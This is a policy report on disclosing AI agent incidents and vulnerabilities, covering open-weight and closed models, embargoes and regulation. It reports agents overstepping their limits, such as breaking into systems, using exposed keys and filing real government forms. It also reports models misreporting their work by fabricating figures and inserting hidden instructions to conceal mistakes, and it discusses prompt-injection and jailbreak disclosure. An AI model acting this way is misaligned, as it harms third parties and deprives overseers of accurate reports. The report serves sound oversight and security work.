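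Similarity to earlier examples is a poor test for whether to disclose incidents that affect outsiders, though it is reasonable for a research paper, whose readers learn little from a tenth example. DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and then its moderator had to clear away thousands. He could not have learned whom to contact from a system card describing agents that use the internet in unintended ways. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

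Google also kept an incident from the public. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test by guessing login credentials, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The method was simple enough that other developers could have checked their own test runs for it during those two months.

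Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a set of smaller incidents, including the visa applications. It had asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer.

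Anthropic told the agencies and the White House, and published its report on 9 October, although it considered these cases much less serious than its earlier break-ins and their real-world impact minimal. OpenAI had also considered the wiki posts minor, but it reached the opposite conclusion about disclosure. I think Anthropic made the better decision, because the visa applications turned out to matter a good deal to officials, and outsiders can't correct a developer's judgement that an incident is minor if they never hear about the incident.

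Ghaffary explains in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the report left out the names of most organisations involved, at the request of some of them. This protects victims whose systems may still be vulnerable, but it leaves readers with only the developer's account of what happened. When the victim was willing to speak, as in Philadelphia, readers got a second, more critical account.

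### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, eleven days after its statement about the wiki, OpenAI published a set of rules for itself in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what is still unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

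- cases that need little further work, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- larger investigations, including those that may involve notifying third parties, with no fixed date.

OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Each report describes what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and how it is responding.

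The first six reports came out on the same day. IT-Online lists them, and calls them vulnerabilities, although they describe things that models did.

| What the models did | Did it reach outside OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model added unrelated instructions, including to disregard its normal constraints, to 27 summaries it used to continue long runs | No sign of it |
| During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to such summaries to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing data | No sign of it |
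| A model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an exposed access key without permission, then made the figures up | Yes, through somebody else's key |
| A model worked out the answer to a question about lakes, then uploaded the file to the internet so that it could cite it | Yes, on a public site |
| Models used an internal software repository as a message board while looking for missing files | Mainly internal |
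| Agents told to use only local files shared their work through public file-hosting sites | Yes, at public addresses |

The first two are useful to anyone who runs agents for long periods. Yue's agent seems to have lost an instruction when its software condensed the record of the run. In OpenAI's cases, the model added instructions at that step, so an investigator should compare the text before and after to check for both lost and added instructions.

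OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs. For example, the 27 summaries would be 2.7% of 1,000 summaries but 0.00027% of ten million, so readers can't tell whether the fault is common or rare without knowing the total. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company did not present the six reports as a complete list or as representative of the most serious cases.

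Publishing within six or twelve business days would be a large improvement on OpenAI's past practice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that it had often waited to publish incidents until it had several or could add them to a system card. One of the six incidents dates from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

The rules are weakest for incidents with victims. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slow track, and the Medicare breach presumably would have too, so the cases that matter most to outsiders have no publication date. Because the rules favour incidents with new mechanisms, they could also exclude another incident like DseWiki. OpenAI could fix both problems by promising to publish a short notice within a few days whenever an agent enters or changes somebody else's system, even if the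 behaviour is familiar, with the explanation to follow later.

### What other developers publish

Unlike OpenAI's six reports, Anthropic's reports on its break-ins include the number of transcripts the company searched, so readers can estimate how common the break-ins were. However, Anthropic has published in batches after its reviews and has not made a comparable promise to publish within a set number of days. Meta's best-known disclosure concerned a single incident in August, and Google's followed a journalist's question.

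Developers of open-weight models have published the least about incidents, though they also could know about fewer of them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, among the companies that reported incidents months late. The best-documented Kimi incident, the escape from a test environment in August, became public because Frontier Security, which had run the test, announced it.

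Open weights don't do much to excuse Moonshot's failure to publish reports like OpenAI's. OpenAI's first six reports mostly concern training runs and unreleased models, and Moonshot can read the traces of its own training runs as easily as OpenAI can.

### The Manifold ledger

Manifold Security, an AI-focused cybersecurity company, has tried to measure how much companies disclose. It compiled a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. As of 30 October, the ledger contained 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, ranging from sandbox escapes to attacks on software supply chains. For each, Manifold counted the days from the agent's first action to the disclosure and checked which details were public.

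The median delay was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of incidents (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven). Of all the "core details" of the agents' setups, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, 92% were not fully public.

Manifold sells security products, so it benefits if companies worry about agents and the gaps in what they know. That interest doesn't make its figures wrong, and the low share of exact versions fits the cases in this report fairly well. But IT Brew doesn't report how Manifold searched for incidents or what it counted as full disclosure, and either choice could change the percentages a lot.

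The 70-day figure includes the time before anyone noticed the incident. It may also be too low, because an incident enters the ledger only after somebody discloses it. Suppose ten incidents happen on 1 July, and companies disclose five after 30 days and five after 150. A ledger that closes on 30 October, 121 days later, contains only the first five, so its median delay is 30 days, while the median for all ten is 90. Manifold's most recent incidents have the same problem, since a September incident could be in the October ledger only if somebody disclosed it within two months.

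Disclosure delays can be measured only for incidents that are eventually disclosed. An expert quoted by Reuters, in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. The ledger therefore can't show how common agent incidents are or which developer has had the most.

### What public databases can hold

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor have the same limits on a larger scale, since both depend mostly on news reports and other public material. They are good at preserving what people said at the time. An entry on the Philadelphia tip can include the date, the text of the tip, Anthropic's explanation and the police's objection, with links to each, and it will remain available after a company rewrites its web page.

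Entries in these databases can only include published information. Neither database has the transcript of the Philadelphia run, so researchers can't use them to check whether Claude was writing example content or trying to deceive. The databases also weren't designed around agents, so Pustozerova and colleagues had to rely on another researcher's classification of the entries to chart agent incidents in the OECD monitor.

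Counting entries is also risky because editors can divide the same events differently. The 20 visa applications could be one incident, two (one for May and one for August) or 20. Anthropic's October report could be a single entry or a dozen. The number of entries may rise because there are more incidents, because more journalists are interested in them or because an editor splits cases more often. The databases are more useful for finding examples of a particular failure, and a researcher can then ask the developer or the victim for details.

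### How a report can do harm

The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried about reports leaking data and about attacks on the reporting system. Leaking personal data is the most obvious danger. If Anthropic published the full trace of its January break-in, it would again expose the person whose information the model read. The public only needs to know what kind of information it was.

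Trade secret claims are harder to judge, because companies can use them as an excuse. A system prompt may reveal how a product works, but it may also contain the instruction that caused the incident. A company can usually publish that instruction and share the rest only with investigators. Manifold counts system prompts among its core details, so a perfect score on its measure isn't necessarily desirable. Details that would help somebody repeat an attack need separate treatment.

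A report can also blame the wrong party. Hugging Face avoided this in its first announcement by saying that it didn't know which model had attacked it. If it had wrongly guessed a well-known open-weight model, that model's developer would have had no logs to clear itself. Early reports should name a model only if it appears in a trace or a bill. They should also distinguish the model's developer from the company that ran it, because a scaffold with too many permissions can make a model seem at fault when it isn't.

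Rules that force companies to publish details of incidents give outsiders a reason to cause them. Somebody who wants to know how a competitor's agent works could plant an instruction on a web page, wait for the agent to read it and do something reportable, and then study the report. A campaigner or an investor betting against the company could do the same to create bad publicity. The best protection is for the company to keep a copy of everything the agent read, so that it can show where the instruction came from. It should have to show this, because a company could also falsely claim that somebody tricked its agent.

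Criminals can send false notices. For example, they could pose as an AI company, announce a break-in by email, and include a malicious link to the supposed evidence. Recipients should check a notice by calling the company on a number it has published, and companies should suggest this in their notices.

### A model report

In this invented case, the haulage firm Marlow Freight runs an agent on Heron 2, an open-weight model it rents from the host Cloudbarn. The agent entered a warehouse company's booking system. Marlow phoned the warehouse company and published this report two days later.

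| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | First public report, 12 March. Marlow will update it by 19 March, even if it has learned nothing new. |
| What happened | On 10 March, from 02:10 to 02:34 UTC, Marlow's delivery agent logged in to a warehouse company's booking system with a password it had found in a public code repository. It moved 11 loading slots. |
| Who is affected | The warehouse company, which asked Marlow not to name it, and four other hauliers. The warehouse restored the slots by noon the same day. |
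| Discovery | A Marlow employee noticed the changed slots at 08:15 on 10 March. Marlow's monitor raised no alert. |
| Notification | Marlow phoned the warehouse at 08:50 and Cloudbarn at 10:00. The warehouse told the four hauliers that afternoon. |
| Model and setup | Heron 2, version 2.1, hosted by Cloudbarn without fine-tuning. Marlow built the scaffold, which let the agent log in to any website without approval. |
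| Established | The agent's trace and the warehouse's own log agree on the login and all 11 changes. |
| Not established | The agent opened a customer list. Marlow has not yet checked whether it copied the list, and has advised the warehouse to assume that it did. |
| Likely cause | Marlow told the agent to get the earliest possible slot and set no limit on how. Marlow has not yet rerun the task to test this. |
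| Other cases | Marlow searched all 6,200 of its runs since 1 January and found one similar attempt, which failed. It has told the company concerned. The search says nothing about other users of Heron 2. |
| Action taken | Marlow stopped the agent at 08:20 and saved its records. The warehouse changed the password. The agent will stay off until a person has to approve every new login. |
| Withheld | The location of the password, customers' names and the full trace. The warehouse has a copy of the trace, and investigators can ask Marlow for one. |

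## Publishing vulnerabilities in closed and open-weight models

Publishing a vulnerability can help attackers as well as defenders, because the weakness may still be there. Over about three decades, software companies and security researchers have developed customs for handling this. These customs assume that a fixed version will gradually replace the flawed one, so they work fairly well for closed models and less well for open-weight ones.

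### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a payroll program. She tells the manufacturer privately, and the manufacturer checks the flaw, writes a fix and asks her to confirm that it works. Meanwhile they agree on an embargo, a period in which neither tells the public. Once customers can install the fix, the manufacturer publishes an advisory with a CVE number, the flaw's identifier in the standard public catalogue. Customers can then check whether they have the flawed version.

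CISA wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The document recommends that manufacturers acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and look for other flaws of the same kind. Researchers can also report through an intermediary, such as CISA.

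An embargo gives the manufacturer time to fix a flaw, but someone else may find it before the embargo ends. If the chance of this is 10% each month, it is 27% over three months and 72% over a year. CISA therefore warns that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, and that leaks become more likely as more people learn the secret. It also advises against silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it, because customers are much less likely to install them.

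Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying what the fix changed. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws, cites cases in which models turned public fixes into working attacks within hours. It is less clear whether attackers in general have become faster. The security company Mandiant reports that attacks now begin, on average, before the fix comes out, but VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure has stayed flat. Both could be right, since a few very early attacks can pull down the average time to exploit without changing the share.

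Aspen Digital observes that recent models, including Claude Mythos Preview, have made it much faster to find flaws, but that organisations don't yet fix them any sooner.

### What counts as fixing a model

Developers can usually fix a flaw in an agent's scaffold like any other software bug, often by changing a few lines of code. A flaw in the model itself is harder to fix. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning a model to remove a weakness is unreliable and sometimes only hides it better. Retraining from scratch would be more dependable, but it costs too much to do for every flaw.

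A developer can instead put a filter around the model, but can make everyone use it only if the model is closed.

It can also be hard to decide when a model is fixed, because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a fix reduces an attack's success rate from 30% to 2% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An advisory should therefore give the success rate per attempt before and after the fix.

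Developers of closed models can also withdraw a flawed version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, that it can roll back a model worldwide, as it did with the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o. Z.AI told the Institute it can do this within 12 hours. A rollback can't reach downloaded copies of Z.AI's open-weight models, but a repository can stop offering the flawed version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users.

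### Hijacked agents and attackers with their own copies

Suppose Heron 2, the invented open-weight model that Marlow Freight rents from a host, has a weakness that lets hidden text on a web page take control of an agent. The attacker is hijacking somebody else's agent, so an update protects the victim. If the developer releases a better version, the host can install it for all its customers, including Marlow. A company that runs its own copy has to install the update itself, but it has good reason to because its own data is at risk. An embargo gives these companies time to update before more attackers learn about the weakness.

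Now suppose that Heron 2 has a different flaw, a jailbreak that lets a user get around its refusal to help with break-ins. A criminal who runs a private copy has no reason to install a version that refuses more reliably, and that copy will work as before even if every honest user updates. The victims may never have used Heron 2, so they can't protect themselves by updating it. An embargo therefore can't solve this problem, however long it lasts.

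If Heron 2 were closed, one fix could deal with both problems, though perhaps imperfectly. The criminal would be using the same service as everyone else, and would lose access to the vulnerable version when the developer replaced it.

Even with open-weight models, researchers have a reason not to publish every jailbreak in full on the day they find it, because detailed instructions could help people who would not have found the jailbreak themselves. The extra danger may be smaller than it looks, because people can also remove a model's refusals cheaply by fine-tuning it, as researchers did in several studies that Zingg and colleagues cite. Still, most readers of an advisory only need to know what harmful help the model can give and how reliably, so that they can strengthen their own systems. The finder can share the method privately with developers who are training new models and with researchers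 who want to check the result.

### How long an embargo protects people

The value of an embargo on a hijacking flaw depends on how quickly deployers update. In this invented example, the share of deployments still exposed *t* days after a fix is

0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−t/15).

This means that 20% of deployments never update, and the number of others that haven't yet updated halves every 15 days. If the developer publishes the attack on the day of the fix, all deployments are exposed, compared with 40% if it waits 30 days and about 21% if it waits 90 days.

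Waiting 30 days reduces the exposed share by 60 percentage points, while waiting another 60 days reduces it by only 19 more. By day 90, about 94% of the deployments still exposed will never update, so a longer embargo would barely reduce the exposed share. With a closed model, the developer could update everyone on the first day and publish soon afterwards.

The formula assumes that deployers know they should update. If the developer says nothing, many may not update an agent that still works. Suppose the same 20% never update, but the number of others who have yet to update halves every 60 days instead of every 15.

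| Days since the fix | Exposed if the developer announces an urgent update | Exposed if the developer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 40% | 77% |
| 60 | 25% | 60% |
| 90 | 21% | 48% |

In this case, 90 days of silence leave more deployments exposed than 30 days with an announcement. Silence also does not stop attackers who already know about the flaw.

The developer can compromise by announcing an urgent update immediately and keeping the details of the attack private for a month. Attackers will then know that the new version fixes something. If the fix is in the scaffold's code, they may identify the vulnerability within hours, and keeping the details private will be of little use. A change spread over billions of weights is harder to interpret, though attackers can still compare how the old and new versions behave.

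Hosts can greatly reduce the exposed share. Suppose they run 60% of deployments and update all of them on the first day, while the other 40% follow the original formula. The exposed share is then 16% on day 30 and about 8.5% on day 90. A developer of an open-weight model who wants to protect people quickly should therefore contact the largest hosts first.

Restricting access to the only AI model that can find a flaw keeps the flaw secret for only a limited time. *SoK* estimates that open-weight models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later, and identifies one open-weight model that was indistinguishable from a restricted model released to partners four months earlier. It would therefore be hard to justify a year-long embargo on the ground that only a restricted model can find the flaw, since by then anyone might be able to find it with a downloaded model.

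### Who should hear about a flaw in an open-weight model

Many people keep using models with known problems. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models, or 22%, in the code of at least one open-source project. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in more than 1,200 public applications. One of them, a small sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and was the base for 24 other models, although the database included a warning that loading its file could run malicious code.

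A project's code can name a model even if nobody runs the project, so we can't use these figures to estimate what share of real deployments is exposed. They also mostly concern unsafe files and backdoors, not jailbreaks or prompt injection. But unsafe file formats are relatively easy to avoid, since safer ones exist. If people overlook public warnings about files, they will probably overlook some warnings about a model's behaviour too.

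A report about a widely used open-weight model has several possible recipients, and each can do something different with it.

| Recipient | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Release a fixed version and say which older versions have the flaw |
| Hosts | Install the fixed version for their customers |
| Model repository | Put a warning on the pages of the model and its known derivatives |
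| Makers of derivatives | Repeat their fine-tuning on the fixed version and test the result |
| Deployers | Install the fix, or limit what the agent can do until one is available |

A finder cannot realistically tell everyone who hosts, adapts or deploys an open-weight model about a vulnerability in secret. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 87% with 200. The finder could first tell the original developer, a few large hosts and the repository. The makers of derivatives and the deployers would then hear on the day the developer announces the update, before anyone publishes the method.

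A repository could find many derivatives by using the tags that record which model each one came from, as Nguyen and colleagues did. This would miss private copies and untagged derivatives. Developers of derivatives who do get the warning may still be unable to use the new version immediately. Zingg and colleagues point out that an update to the original may not apply to a modified model, or may break the systems built around it.

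Deployers can act on a warning only if they know which models they run. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that, for this reason, CISA tells US federal agencies to keep an inventory of their open-source components. If an agency can't see how an "open source" AI system was trained, CISA advises treating it as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing it more strictly.

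Criminals can also exploit an urgent update by offering a poisoned copy of the model under the real one's name. The developer should publish the hash of the fixed file, and deployers should check their download against it before installing.

### Bug bounties, safe harbours and CVE numbers

Researchers have been adapting coordinated disclosure to AI for several years. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) proposed extending it beyond security vulnerabilities to other flaws in machine-learning models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard reports and better ways of passing them between organisations. It used "flaw" broadly enough to include problems that arise without an attacker.

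*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% offered no way to report flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Some companies run bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. When policies addressed particular AI flaws, they accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time but reports of jailbreaks only 27% of the time.

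The difference makes some commercial sense, because a prompt injection usually harms a customer, while a jailbreak may harm a stranger. But it leaves researchers with the fewest places to report the flaws that attackers can exploit on their own copies of the model. A developer of open-weight models can't repair the copies already in use, but accepting these reports could still help it avoid the same weakness in its next model.

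Researchers also need some protection from legal action. A safe harbour is a company's promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to sue over it. CISA provides sample wording, which also commits the company to say publicly that the research was authorised if a third party sues the researcher. Safe harbours matter most for closed models, because researchers have to test them on the company's own service, whereas they can test open-weight models on their own machines.

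CVE numbers work reasonably well for flaws in agent products. Pustozerova and colleagues list several examples, including EchoLeak and flaws in GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant) and Copilot Studio (a tool for building agents). Jack Nelson of Ivanti told IT Brew that CVE records are a decent, though imperfect, guide to what companies should disclose about rogue agents. CISA official Lindsey Cerkovnik says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should be better represented in the CVE programme.

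The system works less well when no single component of an agent is at fault, because it may be unclear who should request the number or write the fix. Derivative models cause a similar problem, because a record that names only the original model won't help somebody who has downloaded a renamed copy.

The developer of a closed service can repair a flaw before outsiders know about it. Customers have nothing to install, so a silent fix does less harm than it would with downloaded software. But customers who aren't told about the flaw may not know to search their old logs for an attack. An advisory should therefore give the dates when the service was vulnerable, even if every customer is now safe.

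Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of covered digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must also have coordinated disclosure policies from 11 December 2027, according to TechInformed. By contrast, Pustozerova and colleagues note that a flaw like EchoLeak falls outside Article 73 of the AI Act unless it leads to one of the harms the Act lists.

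### Weaknesses that several models share

Some attacks work on many models, including models from different developers. According to Zingg and colleagues, attacks that researchers develop with full access to an open model's weights can sometimes transfer to unrelated models. Publishing a flaw in one open-weight model may therefore expose users of a closed model whose developer does not know about it.

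Finders can test other models before they publish, but they can't test every version and scaffold. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an open question how to tell whether a vulnerability generalises. An advisory should list the models the finder tested, with the results, because readers may otherwise assume any model it doesn't mention is safe.

Current reporting channels do little to warn other developers when models share a weakness. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone who found a shared weakness would have to work out which developers to tell and fill in a different form for each.

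Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. It produces one standard report, with as few as six required fields, and lets the reporter send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. They designed it with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face. They have not yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and they have not yet addressed flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which they leave to future work. The tool could therefore help more with a weakness shared by several well-known models than with one that 300 derivatives have inherited.

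Developers also have an agreement to warn one another directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, have signed it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute describes three kinds of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities that could compromise a model's safety or security;
- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them;
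- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society.

The Institute could not establish how the companies use the agreement in practice. Its entries for DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba, which all publish open-weight models, don't mention the agreement. If those companies are not part of it, anyone who finds a vulnerability would have to tell them separately.

Developers whose models share a weakness also have to agree on when to publish it. Suppose one closed model's developer needs two days to fix it, another needs 20, and the developer of an open-weight model needs 30 to release a new version. If the first developer publishes on day two, it exposes the other two companies' users. If all three wait until every open-weight deployment has updated, they will never publish. Publishing on day 60 would give the open-weight model's deployers 30 days to install the new version, though on the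 figures in the earlier example, 40% of those deployments would still be exposed. If attackers started using the weakness before then, the developers should publish sooner, because deployers would need the details to protect themselves.

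## Whether disclosure duties should differ for open-weight and closed models

Whether open-weight models should have different disclosure rules depends on the duty, because their developers can document their own tests but rarely see what other people's copies do. The four relevant duties are documenting the model before release, reporting incidents to an authority, notifying whoever can fix a vulnerability, and giving a public account of what happened.

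Most participants in this debate addressed the related question of whether governments should test, restrict or ban open-weight models. Their arguments also apply to disclosure, but not always as strongly, because writing a report is a much smaller burden on a developer than withholding a model.

### US policy since 2024

President Biden asked the Commerce Department in 2023 for advice on powerful models with public weights. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received more than 330 comments, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*. In July 2024 the agency advised the government to gather more evidence before regulating. Under its proposal, officials would monitor the models' capabilities, risks and benefits, including the gap in capability between open and closed models. They would compare their findings with specified thresholds and act only if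 the risks became significant enough.

A month later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which took the opposite approach. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications". Fenwick pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer "controlled", and that it was unclear whether this included published weights. The duty to prevent modifications was even stranger for an open model, since developers publish weights partly so that other people can modify them. The governor vetoed the bill, but it is a good example of a rule written with closed models in mind.

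In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which the government can examine certain models during the 30 days before release. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that an exempt model might still be reviewed later if its capabilities increase sharply.

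This resembles the NTIA's plan to wait and watch, except that the NTIA wanted thresholds. The White House doesn't intend to publish its framework, so outsiders can't check whether it includes thresholds or who would notice an open model crossing one.

### The same duties for equally capable models

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption makes no sense. He asks why Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 should excuse that model from the same rigorous testing as the closed version 1.1, which had altered another company's systems. If an agent damages a company's systems, the company has the same repairs to make whether the model is open-weight or closed.

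Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and says that testing should settle whether they are riskier. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues more generally for mandatory vetting of frontier models before public release.

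Equal treatment can also mean few rules for both open-weight and closed models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues for treating security concerns as concerns about AI in general rather than about one type of model. Cato mainly worries that government will restrict how the industry develops, so it would presumably support equal duties only if they were light.

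Opponents answer that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will strip out its safeguards, so the model they use will differ from the one the developer tested. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their answers. This reply is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model runs the fine-tuning service and can watch for abuse, while nobody watches a person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

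The objection is much weaker against documentation than against safeguards. If a developer tests its model with the safeguards removed and reports that it can break into a typical company network, the finding remains useful after a criminal has modified the model. The documentation only has to cover the model both with and without its safeguards.

Incident reports are a harder problem for equal duties. Suppose a closed model and an open model are each involved in 50 break-ins a year. The closed model's developer finds 30 in its logs, while the open model's developer hears about three from victims. If both fully comply with the same law, the authority will receive ten times as many reports about the closed model and may conclude that it is ten times as dangerous. If the authority applies the same duty to both, it would at least have to publish how each developer looks for incidents, so that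 readers don't assume fewer reports mean a safer model.

### Lighter duties for open models

The case for lighter duties begins with marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what people could already do. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, told the NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with older technologies such as the internet. Suppose 40 of 1,000 would-be intruders succeed with existing tools, and 46 succeed once a new open model comes out. The model's marginal risk is six break-ins, although intruders may well use it in all 46.

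CDT weighed this against the benefits of openness, which it grouped as distributing power, speeding up innovation and ensuring transparency. It warned that limits on open models could hurt small firms most, many of which build their products on free pre-trained models. It also said more rigorous research into particular risks was needed, and feared that broad regulation based on speculation would sacrifice substantial benefits.

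Two years later, 25 organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft, made a similar argument in the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that outsiders can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

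The signatories don't ask for an exemption from incident reporting. They also concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". This supports lighter reporting duties for developers, since it would be unfair to punish a company for failing to report what it could not see. But it also makes the letter's standard, that rules should wait for demonstrated harms, harder to meet, because harms have to be recorded before they can be demonstrated, and those involving open models are the most likely to go unrecorded.

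The marginal-risk argument has the same difficulty. To estimate the six extra break-ins in the example, researchers would need to know how many intruders succeeded and which model each had used. Few victims know this, so the absence of reported harm from open models is weak evidence about whether the marginal risk is low or high. CDT's request for better research was reasonable, but a general exemption from disclosure would make that research harder.

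Inspection can replace some disclosure for open-weight models. Outsiders can measure an open model's hacking skills, as the British and American testing institutes did with Kimi K3, so the developer's own figures matter less than they would for a closed model. But the weights contain no record of what went wrong in training or what any particular copy did. Inspection should therefore reduce a developer's disclosure duties only for the parts it has published.

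Small developers have a better claim to lighter duties, whether their models are open or closed. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* describes a draft federal law that would apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than about 10²⁶ operations. A startup with less revenue would be exempt whether or not it published its weights. Also exempting all open models would mostly help large companies such as Meta.

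Money also affects who makes these arguments. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. The letter's signatories have financial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. OpenAI signed the letter within days of Axios reporting that it was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, so a company's signature may be weak evidence of which duties it would accept.

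### Heavier duties before release

Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argue that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer that underestimates its closed model can correct the mistake later, so a developer releasing open weights has more reason to assess its model correctly the first time.

Suppose, for illustration, that tests miss a dangerous ability in 5% of models. If a closed developer notices after 30 days of use and withdraws the model, the average exposure is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 days per release. If copies of an open model stay in use for 720 days, the average is 36 days. The open developer would have to reduce the share of models in which tests miss a dangerous ability to about 0.2% to match the closed developer's average.

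Özcan and colleagues would apply this standard to only some open models. They propose a tiered system in which public AI safety institutes develop the tests and risk thresholds, and most models stay open. If a model exceeds the thresholds but would be useful to science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, roughly as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others might use it in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

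Voluntary assessment was uneven in 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 with minimal constraints, and R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Such benchmarks are a poor measure of weapons knowledge, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so the scores don't prove that R1 was more dangerous. Readers had no common test for comparing the two models. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights and no public assessment against its own safety framework.

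Requiring developers to publish whatever tests they ran would not fix this. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company will skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if its reporting duties depend on them and the law sets no minimum. For open models, the minimum should include tests of a version fine-tuned to remove safeguards, because somebody will probably make one.

Heavier duties may well achieve little, because a developer can't test a scaffold that nobody has invented yet, and a delay protects people only until another company releases an equally capable model. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the cybersecurity concerns credible, but says that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

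These doubts count more against withholding models than against documenting them. Even if another developer releases a similar model a month later, defenders can use the first developer's tests to prepare for both. The tests will still miss some problems, but a developer can find more of them by running the model as a closed service before publishing the weights. Meta did something close to this. According to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*, Muse Spark was closed from April 2026, and Meta later released an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open. A law could require developers who release models this way to disclose incidents from the closed period when they publish the weights.

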